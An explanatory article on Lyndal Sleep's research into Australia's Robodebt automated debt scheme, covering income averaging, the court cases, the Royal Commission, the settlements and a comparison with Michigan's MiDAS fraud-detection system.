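# Lyndal Sleep's research on Australia's Robodebt scheme and its harms to welfare recipients

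## How Robodebt produced false debts, and how Sleep came to study it

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which the Australian government demanded that current and former welfare recipients repay benefits, often when they had received the amount they were legally entitled to. Centrelink, the government service that pays social security benefits, piloted the scheme in 2015 and ran it nationally from 2016 to 2019. Software compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not provide better information, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period, a method known as income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result. The government called the first automated phase the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), a name many researchers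 still use. In 2019, the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not support a debt.

Lyndal Sleep, a social scientist at Central Queensland University, studied domestic violence and welfare law before she turned to Robodebt. According to CQUniversity, she joined its domestic and family violence research centre in 2023, after two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Automated decision-making (ADM) covers any software, from simple rules to machine learning, that makes or supports decisions about people. As a fellow, Sleep mapped such systems in the social services of Australia and the Asia-Pacific, according to the ADM+S profile *Dr Lyndal Sleep*. Her doctorate was on the "couple rule", under which Centrelink assesses two people together if it judges them to be a couple, so one partner's income can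 reduce the other's payment. She has also studied domestic violence and Centrelink debt. Earlier, for her master's thesis at Edith Cowan University, *Pulling down their breaches* (2003), she used interviews, documents and observation at a single Centrelink office to ask why penalties for breaking benefit rules had more than tripled since 1996 without a matching rise in formal appeals. Robodebt, which turned unanswered letters into debts, later raised a similar question on a far larger scale.

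### From tax record to debt notice

Centrelink's records could be compared with tax data from 1991, according to Whiteford's *Debt by design* (2021), but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Catherine Holmes, the former Queensland chief justice who led the later public inquiry, described the old process in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023; overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times). Officers chose about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. A debt might follow only after these checks. The 2015 budget measure that began Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed more than forty years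 to review them.

The new process compared two records made for different purposes. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker in a financial year, but they did not have to give the period of employment more precisely than the year itself. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink. The software flagged people whose totals disagreed, and some of the disagreements came from the matching itself. Henman's *The computer says ‘DEBT’* (2017) describes one such case. When a recipient gave Centrelink an employer's trading name and the employer filed its tax records under a registered company name, the software counted one job as two and doubled the person's income.

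A letter then told the recipient to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure within 21 days. Holmes found that the officials who designed the letter deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number because the expected savings depended on keeping recipients away from staff. The department used whatever postal address or online account it had on file, although many recipients had left benefits years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact.

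Anyone who disputed the figure had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, but Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, others were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

Centrelink averaged a recipient's income if they did not reply, replied without details that explained the discrepancy, or agreed with the figures. Some people logged on, saw the right employer and annual total, and confirmed both, with no warning that Centrelink would then divide the total into equal fortnightly amounts and raise a debt based on the result.

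The system recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged income exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit. Centrelink could add a 10 per cent penalty. It recovered the money from current recipients by cutting their payments. Former recipients had to enter a repayment arrangement, and those who did not respond faced debt collectors and the loss of any tax refund.

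### What averaging does to a year's income

A simplified example shows how averaging could produce a false debt. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides that total by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, though the real income test has more steps.

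| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full rate |
| Asserted overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

The alleged overpayment is (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight, or A$450 × 13 = A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The true debt is zero. With the 10 per cent penalty, the demand would reach A$6,435.

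The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also halves the person's income in the first 13 fortnights, but she claimed no benefit then, so she gets no credit to offset the debt. If the employer had stated exactly when the job began and ended, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. Uneven pay within one continuous job could also produce a false debt, if earnings in a high-paid fortnight had already reduced the benefit to nothing and averaging then moved part of them into a low-paid one.

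Many of the people Centrelink was checking had working lives like this. In 2018 about a quarter of all Australian employees, and 51 per cent of casual workers, had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to figures Whiteford collected. Students often worked for part of the year and received a student payment for the rest. People under 35 accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the reviews that ended in a debt, but just under 39 per cent of payment recipients. Nearly 70 per cent of the debts were based wholly or partly on averaging.

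### The checks that disappeared

Under the old routine, an officer checked a mismatch before it became a debt. In most cases, Robodebt removed both the officer and the request to the employer, the one step likely to show when the person had actually worked. Henman argued in 2017 that this changed how benefits were administered as well as how quickly. Once the process started, each stage triggered the next without an official deciding anything. According to press reports he drew on, managers told staff not to halt a case even when they suspected the debt was wrong, and to send callers and office visitors back to the website even when it did not work for them. Notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, so a recipient who suspected a mistake had little to check.

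Henman had no access to the software, so he worked from media coverage, a Senate inquiry, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about federal agencies) and two decades of research on Centrelink. The Royal Commission later obtained more than 958,000 government documents, and Holmes used them to confirm Henman's main points, including that the scheme failed to match employers' names, removed officers and shifted the burden of proof to recipients.

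The Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the system calculated correctly when it had the right data, and used averages where data were missing. Henman concluded that the algorithm had failed, because it did not apply the income test that Parliament had written. Both can be true, because the division by 26 was accurate arithmetic but applied the wrong rule. Better engineering could have repaired the system's ordinary faults, such as the deletion of income that people had already declared, but not the averaging, which continued despite the improved letters and screens that the department introduced from February 2017 under two further official names.

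### Why an average could not prove a debt

Australian law bases these payments on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when the person needs it. An annual average doesn't show what someone earned in any particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions, explained in the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy why Centrelink had to find the missing information. Social security legislation recognises a debt only where one of its provisions creates it. The Full Federal Court held in McDonald (1984) that Centrelink bears the practical onus of proving a debt. Under the High Court's 1938 Briginshaw principle, an allegation as serious as a debt requires stronger proof.

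The government replied that the scheme was consistent with the legislation and had not changed how Centrelink assessed income. Carney accepted that no provision explicitly outlawed averaging and that nobody had amended the Act. But he objected that Centrelink no longer applied the Act as it stood, because it used one average instead of the varying fortnightly amounts that the law required. Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had raised the same concern in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and stated, falsely in Holmes's judgment, that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

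The order of the steps, rather than any statute, moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Centrelink presented a total and raised a debt if the recipient failed to contradict it or did not respond. The person in the worked example would have had no payslips for the 13 fortnights when she had no job, so she would have needed a former employer to confirm the date she left. Henman noted that the system disregarded pay evidence even when Centrelink already had it on file. The law allowed the penalty for people who had failed to cooperate, and the system likewise presumed that failure from an unanswered letter or an unexplained discrepancy.

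Individual appeals did little to stop this. Between April and September 2017 Carney, then on the tribunal, ruled five times that Centrelink could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not appeal against them, so the people who won kept their money and the scheme continued. The government did not renew Carney's membership that September.

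### The courts, the Royal Commission and the findings of 2026

Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought the two cases that ended the practice, and Whiteford describes both. In the first, Centrelink cut a former student's debt from more than A$3,700 to about A$600 within a week of the filing, then accepted the income she had originally declared, so the court had nothing left to decide. The second concerned Deanna Amato, also a former student, who learned of a debt of just over A$3,200 when the authorities took her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for her pay records, as its officers would have done before 2015, and the debt fell to A$1.48.

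Centrelink then dropped the Amato debt but refused to pay interest on the money it had taken, so the case continued. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court ruled that the finding of a debt was irrational in the legal sense, which the government had conceded a week earlier. The penalty and the seizure of the refund were therefore also invalid. Centrelink had stopped relying solely on averaging that month, and the scheme ended in mid-2020.

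A class action on behalf of recipients was settled in November 2020. The government agreed to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people, cancel A$398 million in outstanding debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other things, a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, the release of business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and a body with power to audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, and rejected a closing proposal to open Cabinet documents to freedom of information requests.

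Evidence from the Royal Commission also reopened the class action. In 2024 two recipients sought to appeal against the first settlement, arguing that their side had agreed to it without seeing documents that emerged later. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes the agreement that followed, which totals A$548.5 million and includes no admission of liability. The total consists of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The lawyers proposed that A$71.25 million of the compensation go to the company that had funded the litigation. The terms also cover people close to a recipient who died, if the debt materially contributed to the death and the death materially contributed to their own psychiatric illness.

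The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, and about 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) that fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027 and that payments for individually assessed claims should begin in mid-2028.

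On 11 March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two former senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. It cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the NACC cleared Morrison because he was entitled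 to rely on departmental advice.

### Scale and cost

Published totals for Robodebt differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The largest, about 1.15 million, counts reviews. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 in the OCI phase, 681,292 in the second phase and 247,459 in the third. Not every review produced a debt, and the official figure for those that did was nearly 687,000 for 2016 to 2019. Counts of people are lower because one person could face several debts. The first settlement's figure of 373,000 covers people due a refund, which leaves out anyone who received a demand and never paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of "more than 500,000 victims" but does not define "victim".

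The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt itself. The Royal Commission found that implementing, administering, suspending and winding back the scheme cost A$971.391 million, or about A$565.195 million after subtracting the estimated savings. The minister Bill Shorten read out that passage in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The estimate predates the second settlement. SBS News gives the cost to the government as A$2.4 billion, but Information Age reports that sum as the class action lawyers' total for everything "won or refunded to victims". By that description, it includes the return of money that recipients had never owed. Compensation for the harm the demands did comes to A$587 million across the two settlements.

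## The inventory of government systems and the accounts of recipients

Robodebt was one of many automated systems in Australian social services. Sleep set out to map them with Paul Henman of the University of Queensland, who had analysed Robodebt in 2017, and Brooke Ann Coco, a doctoral student at RMIT University. Their *Mapping ADM in Australian social services* (2022) presents 29 case studies as a baseline for other researchers. Sleep was already uneasy about what such a list would leave out, and she later collected the views of the people these systems make decisions about.

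### Twenty-nine systems

The researchers used software to gather material from government websites, official reports, and the general and specialist technology press, and built a history of each system. According to ADM+S's *Mapping ADM Machines in Australia and Asia-Pacific*, they also interviewed developers and "user stakeholders", a term that could mean the agencies that run a system as well as the people subject to it.

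Sleep and colleagues treated automated decision-making (ADM) as "social–cultural–political–technological systems embedded in decision-making processes". On this view, the system includes the rules, staff, forms and deadlines around the software. Robodebt's false debts depended on its letters and deadlines as well as its arithmetic, so an inventory limited to code would have left out part of how the scheme produced them.

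The three authors sorted the systems by adapting a framework that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had developed for artificial intelligence. A related project, ADM+S's *A taxonomy of decision-making machines*, worked on the same categories so that researchers could compare systems from different studies. The change from AI to ADM matters here because a list of AI systems could reasonably have left out the OCI, which applied fixed rules and learned nothing from data.

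The researchers found that Australian social services used ADM extensively, and that the systems differed in type, sophistication, function, purpose and country of origin. Twenty-nine case studies can establish that variety, but they can't show how many systems exist or how many decisions each one makes. A collection of published material also includes only what someone has chosen to publish. The researchers called for much more mapping in social services and across government.

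### Asking the agencies directly

For a second inventory, researchers asked officials about government use of automated decision-making (ADM). The New South Wales Ombudsman, who oversees the conduct of the state's public agencies, initiated and funded the inventory because neither state agencies nor local councils had a specific duty to report their use of ADM. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman et al., 2024) presents the results. Sleep co-wrote it with Kimberlee Weatherall, Paul Henman, Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Rita Matulionyte, Melanie Trezise, Jenny Van Der Arend and Scarlet Wilcock.

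The researchers sent a survey to all 11 state departments, most of the state's 300 or more other agencies and all 128 local councils. The survey covered systems in current or recent use and those planned for the next three years. A second survey collected more detail on a subset of these systems, including their design, testing, legal basis and arrangements for review. The researchers also searched official websites and annual reports by keyword, read the results, and added procurement data. They interviewed public servants for a small set of case studies, including the systems that manage juries and register births.

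Weatherall and colleagues found that ADM use was widespread and growing, for both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions, and that AI was in use or proposed in every state government portfolio. Simple automation and data matching were also common, according to the summary in IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive*. People still took part in most of the decisions, but the researchers judged that further automation was "a short step away". Under Robodebt, the government had taken that step by removing the officer who checked each mismatch.

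The authors call their work "a mapping, not a counting", partly because it is often unclear where one system ends and the next begins. Robodebt's data matching, letters, website and averaging, for example, could count as one system or as four. The survey and the search of public documents also produced different pictures of automated decision-making, and each revealed gaps in the other. Agencies and councils wrote a great deal about automation, but in little depth and with no consistent approach.

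The analysis covers systems reported by October 2023. Agencies later told the NSW Ombudsman about others, and the Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* includes a compendium of systems. The project excluded federal decisions, so it offers no direct evidence about Centrelink. Even with the Ombudsman's backing, a survey can list only the systems that officials recognise as ADM and decide to report.

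### Sleep's objection to inventories

Sleep raised a more basic problem in the same year as the first inventory. Her Qualitative Inquiry article, *From making automated decision making visible to mapping the unknowable human* (2022), argued that mapping is always a political act. According to her abstract, the dominant way of talking about automation concerns efficiency, cost cutting and industriousness, and a researcher who maps the technology in those terms reinforces this way of talking and the future promised in it. She adds that the people subject to the decisions remain invisible, because its "over-confident calculability" leaves no room for what the data do not capture.

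Her alternative was counter-mapping, which describes a field from the standpoint of those with little power in it. She took the idea from critical cartography, the study of how maps express and support power. She used Hodgson and Schroeder's 2002 definition, mapping "against dominant power structures, to further seemingly progressive goals". "Seemingly" is a useful caution, since a counter-map also reflects its maker's aims.

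Robodebt lends some support to her objection. An OCI entry written in 2017 from official statements would have described a data-matching system with a savings target and repeated the government's assurance that Centrelink assessed income as it always had. It would not have mentioned that people were being asked to disprove debts they did not owe.

Still, the problem was more the public's limited access to official records than the records themselves. Government files contained some of the strongest evidence against Robodebt, including the legal doubts of late 2014 and the decision to leave the telephone number off the letter. Recipients could describe how a notice affected them, but most could not find out how the software had reached its figure or what officials knew about it. A full account needs both kinds of source, and Sleep seems to have thought so too, since she later co-authored the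 New South Wales inventory.

The word "user" can obscure the people Sleep was looking for. *Robodebt: A Socio-Technical Case Study of Public Sector Information Systems Failure* distinguishes a system's users, who take part in operating it, from its "usees", the people it affects. Welfare recipients under Robodebt were both, because Centrelink had them enter and confirm the data on which their own debts were based.

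### What recipients described

Sleep published the results of her counter-mapping in *‘This is NOT human services’* (Journal of Sociology, 2024). The title appears to play on the name of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink during Robodebt. She combined document analysis, interviews and web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites. She modelled her study on Joanna Redden's research in Canada, which compared the government's public statements about big data with how agencies used data in practice.

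According to her abstract, Sleep found that people subject to automated decisions experienced them as "oppressive, harmful, punitive and inhuman(e)". The last word conveys both that no human being was involved and that the treatment was cruel. She concludes that such views "can be located" once a researcher looks past the official language, not that most service users hold them. The finding also covers automated decisions across Australian social services, so the four adjectives are not necessarily a verdict on Robodebt in particular.

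Accounts published elsewhere help to separate the two. One about Robodebt comes from #NotMyDebt, a movement that gathered recipients' stories, and is reproduced in RealKM's *Giving language to the people* (2019). The writer described a frightening first episode of anxiety. The debt was explained in a spreadsheet with no fortnightly breakdown, and the writer made five telephone calls to find out what it meant. Three ended without an explanation, the person on the fourth had never heard of the spreadsheet, and the fifth left the writer more confused. The writer ended up "very angry" at having to disprove the debt.

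Without a fortnightly breakdown, a recipient could not check the debt at all. The story shows one harm that resulted: the writer had to answer a claim that nobody at the agency could explain. Nathan Kearney, a musician, had a similar experience. He received a demand for thousands of dollars in 2016 and could not reach anyone in government who would correct it, according to The Star's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022), which describes the notice as the start of a five-year ordeal.

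Automated welfare decisions that did not involve income averaging have also caused problems. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres that work on social security, collected examples through interviews, and Power to Persuade's *Introducing the Economic Justice Australia Automation in Social Security Project* describes several. One man's payment fell automatically to the lower couple rate when he reported his marriage, although his wife lived overseas and they did not share finances. The law gave Centrelink discretion to keep him on the single rate, but nobody considered using it. Sleep had studied this couple rule for her doctorate. In another case, Centrelink recorded a living client as dead, which affected his payment, and the interviewers could not establish which exchange of data had caused the error.

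In these cases, as in Robodebt, a record triggered a decision and the person affected had to deal with the mistake. They differ from Robodebt in scale and legal character. The marriage case involved a failure to use a discretion the law allowed, whereas Robodebt applied an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Distress and deaths

Such testimony can show what kinds of harm occurred and how they came about, but not how common they were. People who post a story online or agree to an interview may have had worse experiences than most. The accounts can also understate the harm, because people who felt too ashamed to speak, or who paid a false debt without questioning it, are missing from them. Measuring how common each harm was would take something like a random sample of everyone who received a notice.

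The Royal Commission could compare what recipients said with internal documents and question the officials responsible, though it was not a survey either. Holmes concluded that the scheme had made many recipients feel like criminals, and that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Two mothers, Jennifer Miller and Kathleen Madgwick, gave evidence about their sons, who had died by suicide after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

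Suicide rarely has a single cause, so a death following a debt notice does not show how much the notice contributed. That has to be judged from each person's circumstances. The evidence from families establishes that the harm could be of the most serious kind, but not how many deaths there were.

In the think tank Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023), Michael D'Rosario and John Falzon tried to quantify the distress by analysing statements from 877 people who had received notices. Nearly half reported significantly raised stress, often with anger. Many also mentioned depression or other mood disorders, though the published summary gives no figure for them.

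D'Rosario and Falzon also scored the statements by computer, using the MPQA lexicon, a list of words labelled by the attitude they usually express. The scale ran from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, and most scores fell between 0.001 and 0.01. Scores this low are hard to interpret. If the score reflects how confidently the software classed a statement as negative, a very low value need not mean that the writer was severely distressed. The scores may also reflect the subject itself, since it is hard to describe a false debt in positive words.

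Their main finding was that unemployed recipients reacted more negatively than those with jobs. They called this a "distress amplification effect" and suggested that an unjust demand does more damage to someone who is already short of money. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison made after the notices arrived cannot establish it. If, on a ten-point scale, unemployed people had averaged 6 before the notice and 8 after it, while employed people went from 3 to 5, the unemployed group would have ended up more distressed even though the notice added two points in both groups. To show amplification, the researchers would have needed to measure each group's distress beforehand or compare recipients with similar people who received no notice.

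People who received notices later in the scheme were less familiar with how to appeal than those who received them before 2018. Per Capita calls the difference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.077 from 813 responses. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5 in 100, so by that standard the evidence is suggestive at most.

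There is also some doubt about whom the 877 people represent. D'Rosario and Falzon describe the analysis as exploratory and the sample as modest, and their summary does not explain how they recruited respondents. They write that they gathered the responses shortly after the system began, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison that includes notices sent after 2018. Nobody can therefore safely apply the figure of nearly half to the 373,000 people in the first settlement.

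The personal accounts, the Royal Commission and Per Capita's analysis nonetheless all link Robodebt to serious distress, and trace part of it to how Centrelink treated people as well as to the sum it demanded. Recipients struggled to find a person who could help and did not understand how to contest the claim. This agreement carries some weight because the sources have different weaknesses. The stories come from people who chose to tell them, and Per Capita's scores depend on software, while the Royal Commission had government documents that the other two lacked. The agreement supports Sleep's finding that automated decisions could be punitive and inhumane for the people subject to them, but the share of Robodebt's recipients who suffered this way is unknown.

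## The comparison with Michigan and the dispute over causes

Sleep worked with Joanna Redden to study why a government would build a system like Robodebt, a question that recipients' accounts of its effects cannot answer. Redden's Canadian research had been the model for Sleep's study of service users. *Reimagining failed automation* (Sleep and Redden, 2025), a chapter of the Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence, compares the OCI with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The US state of Michigan used MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to make automatic findings of fraud against people who had claimed unemployment benefits.

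### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency commissioned MiDAS after a severe recession. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent and that the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

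Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a lawsuit brought by five claimants. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire, which the claimant had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. If the claimant did not answer, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Answering could lead to the same result, because some of the multiple-choice options counted as fraud even if the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional. The software had no way to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency or had made a mistake.

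MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a demand for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state seized tax refunds and then part of their wages. The agency demanded US$7,095 in benefits and a penalty of US$28,380 from Patti Jo Cahoo because she had not answered a questionnaire it had posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She admitted that she had stopped reading its messages by then. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for US$19,910 in time, but the agency still took his tax refund. It later declared its finding void and returned the money, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

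Michigan also averaged income. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. Suppose a woman earned US$3,900 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging would assign US$300 to every week, including the weeks for which she had correctly reported no wages. This kind of error produced false debts under Robodebt, and in Michigan it could also make an honest claimant appear to have lied.

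### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93 per cent. It comes from an early review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the rate applied to cases decided by computer alone.

The agency's full review reversed a lower share of the findings, 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*. Together these come to about 44,000 reversals.

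The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed a fraud determination when it could not support the accusation, even if the claimant had not been proved innocent. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging, so reviewers dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

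The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. The agency puts it at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). But in 2017 the agency gave the same number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, and it later upheld many of those findings. Carr reports that some of the falsely accused lost homes or cars, went bankrupt, or still fail credit checks.

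### How Michigan stopped, and what the courts decided

The agency's director ordered an end to automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the Cahoo case. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Australian officials also went ahead despite their own lawyers' doubts.

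In a 2017 federal settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review its past findings and, as it explained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by computer.

Compensation took longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their right to due process, in this case proper notice and a hearing before the state took their property. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only about 3,000 people qualified, because the settlement covered those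 who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard.

The federal case went less well for claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), an appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors. By then only four claimants remained, and each had received notices and a right of appeal before losing any money. The judges decided only that no earlier case had clearly made the notices unlawful, and did not decide whether they were constitutional.

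### The two systems side by side

| | OCI (Robodebt) | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Annual earnings from the tax office and fortnightly reports to Centrelink | Employers' wage records, often quarterly, and people's benefit claims |
| Inference from a mismatch | Overpayment | Overpayment and intentional fraud |
| Human review | None in most cases | None in about 40,000 of the 63,000 cases later reviewed |
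| What the accused had to do | Show what they had actually earned, often years earlier | Rebut the accusation by questionnaire, or appeal within 30 days |
| Penalty | 10 per cent of the debt | Two to four times the overpayment |
| How it stopped | Court challenge and government concession in November 2019 | Agency switched off automatic findings in August 2015 after staff warnings |

Michigan's penalties were much higher. A false debt of 5,850 dollars would have brought an extra charge of 585 dollars under Robodebt and 23,400 dollars in Michigan. MiDAS also accused people of fraud, whereas the OCI formally alleged only an overpayment, so Sleep and Redden's description of both systems as "automated fraud detection applications" fits MiDAS better. Ministers blurred this distinction, however. Don Moynihan, who teaches public policy, recalls in *Robodebt: When automation fails* that the human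 services minister Alan Tudge said on television that people with debts "may end up in prison".

### Sleep and Redden's argument

Sleep and Redden begin with policy, arguing in their abstract that automated fraud detection in welfare "must be viewed as shaped by" neoliberalism (a preference for markets and individual responsibility) and austerity (cuts to public spending). In *Automating Public Services*, an earlier work on systems that governments had abandoned, Redden, Brand and colleagues made the related observation that pressure on public finances leads policymakers to turn to technology to cut costs.

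The history of both systems supports this. Michigan's agency was deep in debt, and Australia's government had a savings target. There is also evidence of suspicion towards claimants. CSG told the Michigan agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought this was too harsh on claimants. In Australia, Scott Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop".

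Sleep and Redden then list the results: error, wrongful presumptions of guilt, heavy burdens, stress and anxiety, and harm to individuals and families. If a policy of suspicion contributed to these, better software would remove only some of them. For example, using correct weekly wages would have cleared many people in Michigan, but the agency would still have treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

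They therefore propose changes to who designs such systems, who checks them and what they are for. Design justice gives the people a system will affect, especially those with little power, a leading part in its design. Casual workers, for example, could have told Centrelink's planners that their pay changed from fortnight to fortnight. An equality impact assessment is a check before launch on whether a policy would fall harder on some groups, as Robodebt did on people under 35.

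Sleep and Redden also want rigorous review and criticism from outside experts. Michigan's experience suggests that the choice of outsider matters, because a reviewer whose job is to help an agency recover money may improve its procedures without questioning its aim. CSG recommended that an examiner check the computer's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire explain the allegation clearly, and the Michigan agency did neither. But CSG also recommended averaging and a tougher attitude to fraud.

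The abstract lists "rights of refusal" without specifying who would hold them. They might let an individual insist on a human decision, or let a community reject a system altogether. An individual right would have done little for people whose letters went to an old address, and it would have given limited protection in Michigan, where staff applied the same rules as the software.

These proposals are part of what Sleep and Redden call a politics of care, meaning welfare policy that puts people's needs first, promotes their health and well-being, and recognises that everyone depends on others. An agency with these aims would have no reason to hide its telephone number. It would still have to decide what to do about a real overpayment, but it could begin by asking why the records differed and whether the person could afford to repay.

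### Other accounts of the cause

Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, told the legal magazine LSJ that Robodebt contained no AI. He said it was "just computers" applying "a really bad decision" that people had made. He argues that automation amplifies human decisions and any ideology or agenda behind them. He is right about the technology, and Lawson similarly described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

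Van den Hengel's idea of amplification is compatible with Sleep and Redden's argument, since they too trace the harm to human choices, but he disagrees with them about what to do next. He would use AI to automate many of Centrelink's decisions and free staff to go out and find people who need help. Sleep and Redden's reasoning implies that a government preoccupied with fraud would use the new technology to look for fraud. Van den Hengel partly concedes this when he says that good results depend on asking AI the right questions. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Michigan Advance, 2026) reports that the state has begun using a tool built on Google's Vertex AI on applications for food aid, and cites MiDAS as a warning.

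In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt debts, blames government for rushing to digital services and for a failure of "governance, design, ethics, and legal rectitude". "Automation as such has not been the issue", he writes. Computers had long helped Centrelink's staff and had prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced people. He contrasts Robodebt with Sweden's student welfare programme, where case officers explained discrepancies in yearly income and gave students an immediate chance to correct them.

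Carney also warns that automation can leave too little room for discretion and unusual cases, and he calls for "genuine co-design", which is close to design justice. He doubts that existing legal remedies are enough, noting that the tribunal corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts. He differs most clearly from Sleep and Redden where a harsh rule is lawful. Michigan law set a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a lawful version of MiDAS would still have imposed it on people who had committed fraud. Better governance would leave that penalty in place, though it would be open to question under a politics of care.

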